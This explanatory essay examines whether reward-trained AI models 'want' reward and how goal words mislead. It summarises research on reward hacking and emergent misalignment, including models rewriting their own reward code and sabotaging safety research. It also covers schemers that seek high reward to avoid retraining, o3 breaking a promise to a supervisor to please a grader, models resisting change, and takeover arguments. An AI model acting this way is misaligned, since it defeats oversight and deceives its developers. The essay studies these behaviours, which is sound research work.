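The idea that trained agents want reward appears in a standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which describes a reinforcement learning agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) quote this passage in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* and discuss the field's "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal can be well thought of as maximising a reward signal. They point out that this is true only of goals that meet certain conditions. For example, it must be possible to rank any two outcomes, even ones as unlike as a walk on the beach and a breakfast. But the hypothesis concerns only whether a reward can express a goal, and an engineer might find a reward that expresses a goal perfectly and still get an agent with a different goal.

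*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) distinguishes reward as the signal that changes what a learner values from reward as what the learner is trying to get. The theory usually gives reward both roles. Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese. The taste sets off a signal in its brain, and the mouse comes to value the sound. De Font-Reaulx compares this signal to light reaching the eye, which helps the brain estimate an object's distance, although the estimate is about the object, not the light.

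*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) bases an influential argument about AI on a similar distinction. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so pressing the button strengthens tendencies such as picking up rubbish it sees. If the robot later discovers what the button does, training hasn't given it a reason to press the button itself. If it cares about putting rubbish away, it has a reason not to, since pressing the button might turn it into a robot that cares about button-pressing.

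Turner acknowledged that an agent could come to want reward. If the robot already picked up rubbish because it expected a reward, the button would strengthen that motive. But he claimed that wanting reward needs its own explanation and doesn't follow from the word "reward". He suggested replacing the word with "cognition-updater", which makes it much less tempting to assume that the robot wants it.

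The essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner corrected this later in 2022 because it isn't generally true of policy-gradient training. That kind of training raises the probability of a rewarded action, and the update can change any weights that affect that probability, including some that had little to do with the original choice. So even a perfect record of why a model acted as it did would not fully show what the reward had strengthened.

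In response to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as in CoinRun. He also points to evolution's selection for fitness. That example refutes the general rule that selecting for something produces agents that want it, but it doesn't show how often trained models do want reward.

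### Systems that do follow reward

Turner later limited his argument to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, in which the agent doesn't use a model of its surroundings to plan ahead. The argument therefore doesn't cover systems that do plan. If winning earns the reward, a Go program that searches through possible moves and picks the one with the best estimated chance of winning is designed to maximise expected reward. Similarly, a company may have a language model write sixteen answers, have another program score them and send the user the one with the highest score. The system as a whole selects for a high score, however the language model produces the answers.

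A policy-gradient method can also produce a network that follows reward. Suppose pulling the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and pulling the right gives nothing. A simple network without memory learns to pull the left lever, and if someone swaps the rewards after training, it keeps pulling the left lever and gets nothing. But suppose an engineer trains a network that has memory and receives its past rewards as input, and swaps the rewards repeatedly during training. If someone swaps them again after training, that network will pull the wrong lever a few times and then switch to the other, although its weights no longer change.

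This is a good objection to any claim that policy-gradient training can't produce reward-seekers. It doesn't rescue the inference from training to wanting, since the same training rule produced the network that ignores the swap. To find out which kind of network they have, engineers need to swap the payoffs and watch. (Strictly speaking, the network with a memory follows the numbers that arrive as its past rewards, and it would follow false ones too.)

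Language models could also come to want reward because they have read about it. Turner had assumed that an agent would acquire other goals before it knew what reward was, as children come to love their friends before they learn any neuroscience. But a language model starts reinforcement learning after reading a large amount of text, some of it about how people train AI. It may therefore reason about reward from the start, and training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this and thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still expects that ordinary training alone won't turn a model into a reward optimiser.

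### Models that cheat on tests

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the reward. For example, a model may write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Many people take this as proof that models want reward.

Turner argues that reward hacking doesn't show that models want reward, because the term covers two different things. A model might tamper with its reward for the reward's own sake, or it might find an unintended way to pass the tests. Nearly all known cases are unintended solutions. When Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained models on milder kinds of cheating and then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward code, the models did so in well under 1% of trials. Turner also warns against relying on what models write while they reason. "To get a higher reward, I should do this"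 could express a desire for reward, but "reward" could also be a loose word for doing well, or the model could be imitating what it has read about AI.

His distinction seems right. A student who copies answers in an exam may want the grade, a parent's approval or an early finish. The copying shows that the student isn't relying on understanding the material, but a teacher would need other evidence to learn the motive.

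*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models and that they knew allowed such cheating. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other situations, though nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to help with code for research on reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

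"It wants reward" is a poor explanation of this pattern. A model that cared only about its score would have had no obvious reason to help a malicious user, since doing so brought it no reward. More likely, the model was trained on many texts in which cheaters are untrustworthy in other ways too, so learning to cheat made it behave more like such a character.

An experiment with the training prompts supports this explanation. In some runs, MacDiarmid and colleagues kept the reward code the same but added a line telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The models still cheated in over 99% of cases, but misalignment in other situations fell by 75 to 90%.

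Other groups have tried to repeat these results with publicly available models. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that a correct program would fail. The model could pass by writing in the expected answers or ending the program before the tests ran. Across five training runs, models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on evaluations such as whether they would frame a colleague. Models that cheated after reading that cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that never cheated.

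Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) had less clear results at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only in some runs and on some tests. On average, the most misaligned models were those whose prompt asked them to cheat, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. But the rates were mostly low and the uncertainty was large, and Golechha, Black and Bloom agreed with a reader that it was hard to conclude much from this part of the experiment. Rewarding a cheat therefore leads to wider misbehaviour in some models, but not automatically.

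### Giving permission in advance

Inoculation prompting means adding an instruction during training that asks for or permits the bad behaviour, then leaving it out afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to copy example answers and no reward is involved. In one experiment, every example was a program that passed the visible test by cheating. Some models were trained with an added instruction to write code that would work only on that test. Once the instruction was removed, these models cheated less than models trained on the same programs without it. With two of the four instructions tested, they also wrote correct programs more often than the model had before training, perhaps because the examples also taught them to follow instructions and lay out code.

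Wichers and colleagues found similar effects with three other habits: agreeing with a user's wrong answers, writing abusive replies, and judging restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned the ambience. They suggest that an instruction works better the more strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. The arithmetic of training makes this plausible. In the two-action example in "What gradient descent and reinforcement learning do", the gradient for the chosen action's score is 1 minus that action's probability. If an instruction raises the probability of cheating from 50% to 95%, the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so an example of cheating changes the model only a tenth as much.

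Across their experiments, instructions that brought out a habit more strongly also tended to inoculate against it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the instructions in the programming experiment worked even though none of them made the untrained model cheat. Small changes in wording could also matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

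Inoculation doesn't always remove the behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied models trained to write insecure code, since this training can make a model malicious in ordinary conversation. Models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" seemed well behaved without it, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the malice back, and even "You write secure code" brought back some of it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same kind of hidden misbehaviour in eight inoculated versions of GPT-4.1.

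Part of the effect may also come from training with any fixed instruction, which ties what the model learns to that instruction. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) credits this explanation to Riché and Warncke. The instruction's content matters too, since Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions, such as not to write code in C#, worked much worse than relevant ones. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also cites work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

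Jose and Stastny tried to give the permission earlier. Before reinforcement learning, they trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model then produced text that praised reward hacking and defended it in debates. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

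So a model's statements about cheating can be a poor predictor of what it will learn from cheating. Documents did have an effect, though, when Jose and Stastny used them to link reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, which the model had not previously connected. Learning to cheat then made the model judge actions that way. They suspect that documents can create a new association more easily than they can undo one the model learned from far more text.

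The inoculation experiments are strong evidence against inferring a model's goals from its reward. It would not have been enough to know that a program gave 1 point for passing the tests and that the model had learned to pass them by cheating to predict whether the model would also frame a colleague.

### Several motives for the same score

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) offer a systematic way to think about what training might produce. They describe a model's behaviour as the result of many "cognitive patterns", or computations that affect what it does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. To judge how strongly training would favour a motive, they draw a diagram of causes and effects and ask whether a model with that motive would act in ways that preserve it.

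Suppose a coding model's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. Some tests are wrong, and the scoring model gives flattery higher scores. Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motive that could earn the highest possible reward. A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as influence once the company deploys the model. A schemer wants something it can get only later, such as a great many paperclips, and seeks high reward so that it survives to pursue that goal. A kludge is a collection of narrower motives, such as passing whatever tests it sees and flattering the scorer, that together happen to earn the highest reward.

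Doing what the developers intended isn't on this list. If 2% of the tests are wrong, a model that always writes correct code passes at most 98%, while a model with any of the other motives can pass them all. Training won't necessarily eliminate the intended motive, because it rarely pushes a model all the way to the highest score, and models often finish training without having tried a cheat that would have raised their score. The result also depends on which motives the model was likely to have in the first place. Human writing may make the intended motive easy to learn, and training may favour simple motives, or motives that need little reasoning to act on.

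Developers can try to tell these motives apart by credibly offering a model a high reward for harmful or useless work. Mallen and Shlegeris call this an honest test.

| Motive | Why it scores well in training | Likely response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Getting reward | It aims at the score directly | Accepts |
| Having influence after training | A high score preserves its influence | Refuses, to avoid retraining |
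| A distant goal, such as paperclips | A high score keeps it in use until it can act | Refuses, for the same reason |
| A collection of narrow motives | Each suits some of the tasks | Depends on which ones the offer triggers |
| Doing what the developers intended | It scores well where the reward is accurate | Refuses |

Acceptance would be informative, but a refusal could come from the safest motive or the most dangerous one. A company that kept only the models that refused might therefore be selecting for skilled schemers.

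The selection model's creators acknowledge that it works badly if early accidents decide everything, for example if a few penalties teach an AI never to try a certain cheat again. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, adds that the original left out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives, which could turn out to be the main influence. A reader also objected to one argument for expecting scheming, that there are far more possible distant goals than ways of wanting reward. Counting possible goals is not enough without evidence about which ones neural networks tend to learn.

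Used carefully, the approach lets us use the reward to form hypotheses about what a model wants. It shows why the hypothesis that a model wants reward deserves to be taken seriously, since wanting reward would produce the behaviour that training strengthens. It also shows why good scores can't prove that hypothesis.

### Changing what a model thinks the grader rewards

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test. If a model acts to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work, then changing its beliefs about the grader should change what it does. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model. They trained one on thousands of invented documents to teach it that OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones. The other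 copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate behavior they had read about.

The reversal is necessary because a helpful model might assume that users like whatever the grader likes. If G is the grader, U is the user and R is how often a copy uses single quotation marks, the measure is

R(G prefers single, U prefers double) − R(G prefers double, U prefers single).

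A positive result means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party and tested whether the measure identified that party. It usually did, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. If the documents said the opposite, it broke the promise 9% of the time, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%,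 a gap of 16 points.

Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests also sided more with the grader. On one coding-style question, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for a version of Kimi K2.5.

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model care about reward in some sense. It also counts against the simple inference, because the early version of o3 and the cheating version of Kimi K2.5 had trained on rewards too, and their behaviour depended much less on what the grader would reward. Someone who knew only that all these models had been trained with rewards could not have predicted the differences.

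The result doesn't settle the dispute with Turner, whose claim was about valuing reward for its own sake, above everything else. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour, even if it values the grader's approval only as a means to something else. The evidence about o3 also comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

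OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight as its training went on. It says that such reasoning isn't harmful in itself, and *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay about the report's published transcripts, questions whether they show such reasoning at all. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 has internal states that track how easy a task is to cheat on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is evidence from inside a model that it was using information about the grader, though a model could do this for any of several motives.

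### "It only predicts the next word"

Most language models produce text one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and the first stage of training scores them on predicting text. The claim that a model only predicts the next word can refer to either fact. People often also take it to mean that the model can't be doing anything else, such as working out an answer or planning a sentence, but that doesn't follow from either fact.

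The training task can still be a good guide to a model's weaknesses. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) called their method "teleological" because they started from the problem models were trained to solve. They reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in a task where likelihood should not matter.

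To decode a simple shift cipher, the reader moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "fgnl" becomes "stay". The procedure is the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a jumble of words, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did much better with a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with shifts that are rare on the internet.

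These numbers are out of date. Later in 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did much better, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks. But it was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, when the answer was likely text. A current model with access to a computer can avoid this difficulty by writing a short program to decode the message.

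The cipher results show a good way to use a training objective. McCoy and colleagues derived a surprising prediction from it and then tested the prediction on the models. If they had treated the objective as proof, they might have concluded that no model of this kind could learn to decode unlikely messages reliably, and o1's improvement would have been hard to explain. A bias towards likely text also doesn't show that a model is only predicting text, just as misreading an unfamiliar word as a familiar one doesn't show that a person isn't really reading.

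*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), found direct evidence against the inference. The researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If the model chose each word without regard for later ones, it would have had to reach the end of the line before looking for a word that both rhymed and made sense.

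The researchers found that the model's internal activity represented possible endings for the second line, including "rabbit" and "habit", before it wrote the line's first word. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", although this didn't rhyme. The same method worked in most of the other poems they tried. So the model had picked an ending in advance and chosen the earlier words to suit it.

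This experiment shows that a model can plan a line of verse, but not that it always plans or has long-term goals. It also doesn't show that predicting text was enough to teach planning, because Claude had gone through later stages of training too.

Training a network to predict text does reward looking ahead, though. A poet who has "rabbit" in mind is more likely to write "starving" than one who has "habit" in mind, so a model that guesses how the line ends will better predict its middle. The network can also use its calculations at each word when it predicts later words, so an error in predicting the rhyme at the end of a line can lead gradient descent to change what the network calculates at the beginning.

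## How to tell shorthand from a misleading claim

"The model only predicts the next word" is a fair description of how most language models produce text, but people are wrong to conclude from it that a model can't be planning a rhyme. In a lot of goal talk, too, the sentence is acceptable and the mistake is in what someone infers from it. Two tests help catch such mistakes. We can replace the goal word with an account of causes (the translation test), and we can ask what the goal word leads us to expect (the prediction test).

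### Replacing the goal word

A reader can apply the translation test by writing down the sentence and the conclusion someone draws from it, replacing the goal word with a causal explanation, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The explanation should cover what varied or changed, what made the change go one way rather than another, and under what conditions.

For example, people often say that a virus wants to spread, and conclude that it will become milder over time because a dead host can't infect anyone. In causal terms, "wants to spread" means that variants which infect more people than their rivals become more common. Suppose a mild variant infects 0.2 people a day for ten days, or 2 people in total. A harsher variant multiplies faster in the body and infects 0.5 people a day, but kills its host after six days. It infects 3 people in total, so it spreads faster than the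 mild one. If it killed after one day, it would infect only 0.5 people per case and die out. Whether the virus becomes milder therefore depends on how many people each variant infects per day and for how long, which can't be inferred from the claim that it "wants" to spread.

This test is stricter than Dawkins's promise that he could always translate his talk of selfish genes into respectable terms, because a sentence can have a good translation that doesn't support the conclusion drawn from the original.

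A translation can also fail because it contains another goal word. "Training optimises the model for reward" is hardly clearer than "training wants the model to get reward". A reader's comment on Turner's essay *Dreams of AI alignment* lists questions that the word "optimisation" tends to hide. What feedback loop raises or lowers the quantity being optimised, and in what contexts does it operate? Does it always have the same effect? What else does it change? The question about contexts would have been useful for CoinRun, where the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

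The main weakness of the translation test is that it only covers conclusions someone has written down, and readers usually draw theirs without noticing. A writer can have a sound translation in mind and still mislead people. Darwin knew what "natural selection" stood for, and compared the phrase to saying that gravity rules the planets, but some of his readers imagined something doing the choosing.

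### What the goal word predicts

A claim that fails the translation test may still be true. For example, "This model wants reward" doesn't follow from the fact that rewards shaped the model, but some models might still want reward. The prediction test involves working out what the goal word predicts that the causal explanation doesn't, and finding out whether anyone has checked.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses Dennett's example of a chess program. It is usually easier to predict the program's next move by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen than by working through its code. This description implies that the program will respond even if its queen is attacked in a way it has never encountered, which anyone with a chess program can test. Freire and colleagues point out that talking this way assumes nothing about what the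 program is really like. The claim that an AI system literally has intentions needs separate support.

A useful prediction has to distinguish the proposed goal from other possible goals. A chess program whose only goal is to win will usually move its queen out of danger, and so will one whose goal is to protect its queen. Telling them apart requires a position in which giving up the queen wins the game. The experiments on reward-seeking used a similar test by teaching copies of a model that its grader and its users wanted opposite things.

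Stating the prediction before seeing the result also helps. Otherwise, someone who has already decided that a model wants approval can say that it agreed with one user to be liked and disagreed with the next to be respected. Because this explanation would fit any behaviour, neither response is evidence for it.

Some statements about goals can be replaced with literal descriptions without losing any predictions. For example, "Evolution wants us to reproduce" can be replaced this way if the speaker means only that traits which led to more offspring tended to spread. This shorthand is harmless as long as nobody treats the goal as a fact beyond the literal description.

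### Six sentences

The table applies the translation test to six sentences.

| Sentence | Translation | Inference that survives | Inference that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The virus wants to spread. | Variants that infect more people than their rivals become more common. | A new variant that passes more easily between people will probably become common. | The virus will become milder to keep its hosts alive. |
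| Giraffes evolved long necks in order to reach high leaves. | Ancestors with longer necks reached more food and left more offspring, who inherited long necks. | Reaching leaves helps to explain why giraffes have long necks. | A species that needs a trait will evolve it. |
| The chess program wants to protect its queen. | The program scores possible positions, and losing the queen usually lowers the score. | The program will usually move or defend its queen when an opponent attacks her. | The program will keep its queen even when giving her up would win. |
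| Gradient descent prefers simple solutions. | Many settings of the weights fit the data, and training reaches some kinds more often than others. | Similar networks with similar training will probably show a similar bias. | The model will have whichever goal is easiest to describe in English. |
| Training will find any loophole in the reward. | If the model tries something that scores well without doing the task, training makes it more likely to do it again. | Loopholes that the model often tries will probably become habits. | The model will learn to use loopholes that it hardly ever tries. |
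| The model resists being changed because training made it want its goal. | Training set the model's weights, and the model sometimes acts in ways that hinder changes to it. | Training is part of the cause of the resistance. | The model has a goal that it will protect in new situations. |

Under the prediction test, saying that the virus "wants" to spread predicts nothing beyond the translation, unless the speaker thinks that the virus plans ahead. The same is true of the giraffe sentence, unless the speaker thinks that needing a long neck makes necks grow. In that case the sentence predicts that necks would lengthen even in a population with no inherited differences in neck length, which selection can't cause. The giraffe translation is also useful because it states a historical claim that could be false. Some biologists have suggested that long necks spread because male giraffes fight with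 them.

"Gradient descent prefers simple solutions" makes a prediction only once "simple" is defined. In the earlier example with two weights, gradient descent ended at the zero-loss pair nearest its starting point. That is simple in the sense of needing little movement, which has nothing to do with how easily a person could describe the result. *Dreams of AI alignment* criticizes amateur theories about whether AI "schemers" would be simpler than "saints", some of them by people who don't know the research on which solutions networks tend to learn. Both characters are easy to name in English, but that doesn't show how easily gradient descent could produce either one.

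Whether training finds a loophole depends partly on how often the model tries it. If a model tries a certain cheat once in every thousand attempts, it will almost certainly come across it in 100,000 attempts. If it tries the cheat once in a million, the chance that it ever does so in 100,000 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095,

or a little under 10%. Engineers shouldn't take much comfort from this, because these chances aren't fixed. When the model has learned one cheat, it may try related ones more often, and a model that has read about a loophole is more likely to try it. "Training will find any loophole" is therefore a sensible thing to assume when designing a reward, although it is false as a prediction.

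The last sentence in the table combines four claims: the model resists changes, it has a goal, the goal causes the resistance, and training produced the goal. Researchers can directly observe only the resistance, which could have other causes. The model might be continuing a familiar kind of story in which an AI fights its makers, or obeying an instruction to finish its task whatever happens.

If a goal is causing the resistance, the model should resist mainly when it expects retraining to change that goal. Researchers could test this by telling the model in some trials that retraining will alter the goal, and in others that it will alter only the layout of its answers. A model that is acting out a story might resist in both cases. To find out whether a particular stage of training produced the goal, researchers would also have to run the trials on a version of the model from before that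 stage.

### Names in AI research

AI researchers can also mislead themselves by putting a goal word in the name of something they have built. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised this habit in a 1976 paper, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". He called such names "wishful mnemonics", a mnemonic being a name that helps a programmer remember what part of a program is for.

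McDermott did not object to naming parts of an ordinary program after their purposes. A programmer who calls a routine SORT knows what sorting is and can check whether the routine puts a list in order. But a researcher who calls the main part of a program UNDERSTAND assumes what the program is supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something. Another option was a name that described how it worked, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. People could then argue about whether finding intersections in a network amounts to understanding.

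Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* repeats one of McDermott's examples. A program stores the idea that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer changes the second label to G1073, the program runs exactly as before, but it no longer seems to contain any knowledge about happiness. The knowledge that seemed to disappear with the label must have come from the person reading it.

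This is the translation test applied to computer code, and it needs some care because a sorting routine called G0034 would also look unimpressive, although it would still sort. Someone should be able to show what the program does without relying on the label.

Grand names can also harm the people who use them. McDermott remarked that if "mechanical translation" had been called "word-by-word text manipulation", its researchers might still have government money. The grander name raised expectations that the programs of the time could not meet.

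Turner's essay applies McDermott's warning to the vocabulary of modern AI. Its list of suspect terms includes "reward", "agent", "optimal" and "power-seeking". A less obvious one is "discount rate". In reinforcement learning, engineers often make later rewards count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The 0.9 is a setting in the training program. It may encourage habits that bring rewards quickly, but it doesn't show that the trained model is impatient, that it discounts its own future at the same rate, or even that it makes plans.

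Turner estimates that such confusions probably wasted about 3,000 hours of his life. He also makes the much stronger claim that many arguments for expecting AI accidents depend on "subtle word games". Several readers agreed that the terms are misleading but rejected this conclusion. One pointed out that evidence of bad terminology isn't evidence that the arguments depend on it.

Turner and a reader disagreed about an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that an AI trained with rewards could eventually try to seize control to get more reward. Turner thought the argument depended on the word "reward". The reader replied that the argument would still hold if the word were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement".

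That is the right way to settle the matter, but the result seems to favour each of them on a different point. After the replacement, it is still reasonable to worry that an AI will pursue something that accompanied reinforcement and that its makers didn't intend. But many things accompany reinforcement, including the finished task, and the new phrase gives no reason to single out the reward itself. The broad argument therefore doesn't depend on the original word, though that word can make the claim that an AI will pursue the reward itself look stronger than it is.

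### What a ban would cost

One reader of *Dreams of AI alignment* objected that giving up goal words would punish people who aren't confused. This reader uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average over possible outcomes, and nobody needs a reminder that no mind is expecting anything. The reader suggested correcting faulty arguments when they occur, rather than correcting vocabulary in advance. Turner answered that he mostly does this already, and that he decided people were confused only after talking to them and finding mistakes that matched their words. He also suggested using replacement terms in private thought, even when keeping the usual ones in conversation.

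The replacements can be very long. Turner's alternative to thinking of "utility" as a single simple thing takes 33 words. An argument with three such phrases in one sentence would be hard to follow and to check for mistakes. A long phrase can also hide vagueness instead of removing it. Turner's replacement for "optimal" may do this, because it refers to the beliefs that an observer attributes to something. In the comments on *Dreams of AI alignment*, another reader asks what a belief is and how anyone could attribute one reliably.

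Another reader recommends asking for an example instead of a definition. Suppose someone says that unbounded optimisation "wants to take over the world". Asked for an example, they describe a powerful AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible and so turns every resource it can find into shoes. A critic can now see where to object. They might doubt that anything like current AI would want something in that way, or point out that seizing resources could have drawbacks. Asking for an example is also quicker than translating the whole argument. But a badly chosen example can mislead, because an argument may work for an AI that makes left shoes and fail for the systems people actually build.

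A ban on goal words could also make it harder to think of good hypotheses. Haig and Westoby made a successful prediction about growth genes in mice by asking what a gene from the father would gain from the mother. They could have stated the prediction without mentioning gain, but the question helped them find it. Similarly, researchers who wonder whether a model is trying to please its grader have a reason to change what the model believes about the grader. Researchers can reasonably use goal words more freely when looking for a hypothesis than when defending one.

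Varella (2018) argues in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* that banning purpose talk from biology lessons would backfire because people would go on thinking about purposes, but less carefully. Varella compares such a ban to drug prohibition and abstinence-only sex education. These are only analogies, so we need studies of learners to know what would happen in a biology class.

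### What readers and learners conclude

Even experts accept more purpose explanations when they are in a hurry. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (Kelemen, Rottman and Seston, 2013), physical scientists judged whether 100 one-sentence explanations were true or false. Thirty gave an unjustified purpose for something in nature, along the lines of "the sun makes light so that plants can grow". The other 70 were controls, including true and false statements about causes. Scientists who had to answer quickly accepted more of the unjustified purposes but remained accurate on the controls, so time pressure hadn't simply made them careless. Humanities scholars showed the same pattern.

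Plants do need sunlight, and a person with a few seconds to answer may notice that connection and miss the words "so that". The result therefore doesn't show that physicists believe the sun has plans. But most people read quickly, so it still gives writers a reason not to rely on readers to translate goal words.

Purpose thinking also seems to go with slower learning. Researchers surveyed 190 students in a university course on evolutionary medicine, and 129 completed the surveys at both the start and the end. The researchers measured purpose thinking by how much students agreed with three statements, one of which was that evolutionary changes arise in response to an organism's needs. At the start, average agreement was 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average score on a natural selection test was 13.9 out of 20. Students who agreed less learned more about natural selection during the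 course. Whether students accepted evolution made no detectable difference to how much they learned.

The result is a correlation, and all three statements were misconceptions about evolution that the instructor had heard from earlier students. The survey may therefore have picked out students with mistaken ideas about natural selection, whether or not those ideas came from a general habit of thinking about purposes. The researchers took the students' earlier test scores into account, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

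A later study tried to change the habit in a course on evolution and health with 51 students. The lecturer explained purpose thinking and set quizzes in which students had to find and correct purpose statements. By the end, the students endorsed fewer such statements and understood natural selection better, compared with 32 students on the same lecturer's physiology course. But the physiology course didn't teach evolution, so the improvement in understanding may have come from ordinary evolution lessons rather than the quizzes. Varella describes a more direct result for explanations of how the body works: students preferred purpose explanations to mechanical ones 61% of the time before a short lecture and discussion on the difference, and only 12% of the time afterwards.

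The kind of goal word also matters. In *Anthropomorphizing Science*, Legare, Lane and Evans (2013) compared three ways of telling children how animals change over generations. As Varella reports it, one version said what the animals wanted, another said what they needed without mentioning desires, and a third described natural selection. The versions about needs and natural selection helped the children about equally, and the version about wants was worse.

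This is slightly surprising, because "evolution responds to needs" was one of the misconceptions in the university survey. Both results could be right if a story about needs is a useful first step but an incomplete explanation. A child who hears that birds needed strong beaks to open hard seeds learns that beaks matter for survival, but an undergraduate also has to learn that needing a strong beak doesn't produce one.

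Human-like descriptions can affect younger children too. *Do cavies talk?* describes an experiment with picture books about animals such as cavies (the group of rodents that includes guinea pigs). Some children heard factual language, and others heard language that gave the animals human characteristics. The researchers then asked whether real animals had such characteristics. Five-year-olds avoided attributing them to animals on 63% of the questions after factual language but only 40% after human-like language, a large gap of about one standard deviation. Among three-year-olds, the figures were 41% and 32%, a much smaller difference relative to the spread of scores. The five-year-olds learned the facts in the books almost equally well with either kind of language, so a test of those facts alone would have missed most of the effect.

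Older students may be harder to mislead. In *Lifting the taboo regarding teleology and anthropomorphism in biology education*, Zohar and Ginossar (1998) argued that teachers should stop treating goal language as forbidden. They reported that high-school students who accepted such language didn't necessarily reason that way, and that biology students who used a textbook full of it didn't give more purpose explanations afterwards. These findings count against a blanket ban in schools, but they don't show that goal language is harmless in an unfamiliar subject, where readers know less and are less able to correct it.

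Language models are unfamiliar to most readers, and their sentences sound like a person's. Freire and colleagues suggest that even grammar may add to this impression, because "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts the program where a speaker would normally be. They also cite research in which people who used language models more often were more willing to attribute some consciousness to them. Darwin expected familiarity to clear up misunderstandings of "natural selection", and this finding gives some reason to doubt that it will do the same for AI. The evidence is weak, though, because people who already think a chatbot is conscious may choose to use it more.

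None of these experiments asked people about machine training, so we can't assume the results apply to it. A direct test would be easy to design. One group could read that training "wants" an agent to collect coins, and another could read that the program reinforced whatever the agent did before touching a coin. Both groups would then predict what the agent will do when someone moves the coins.
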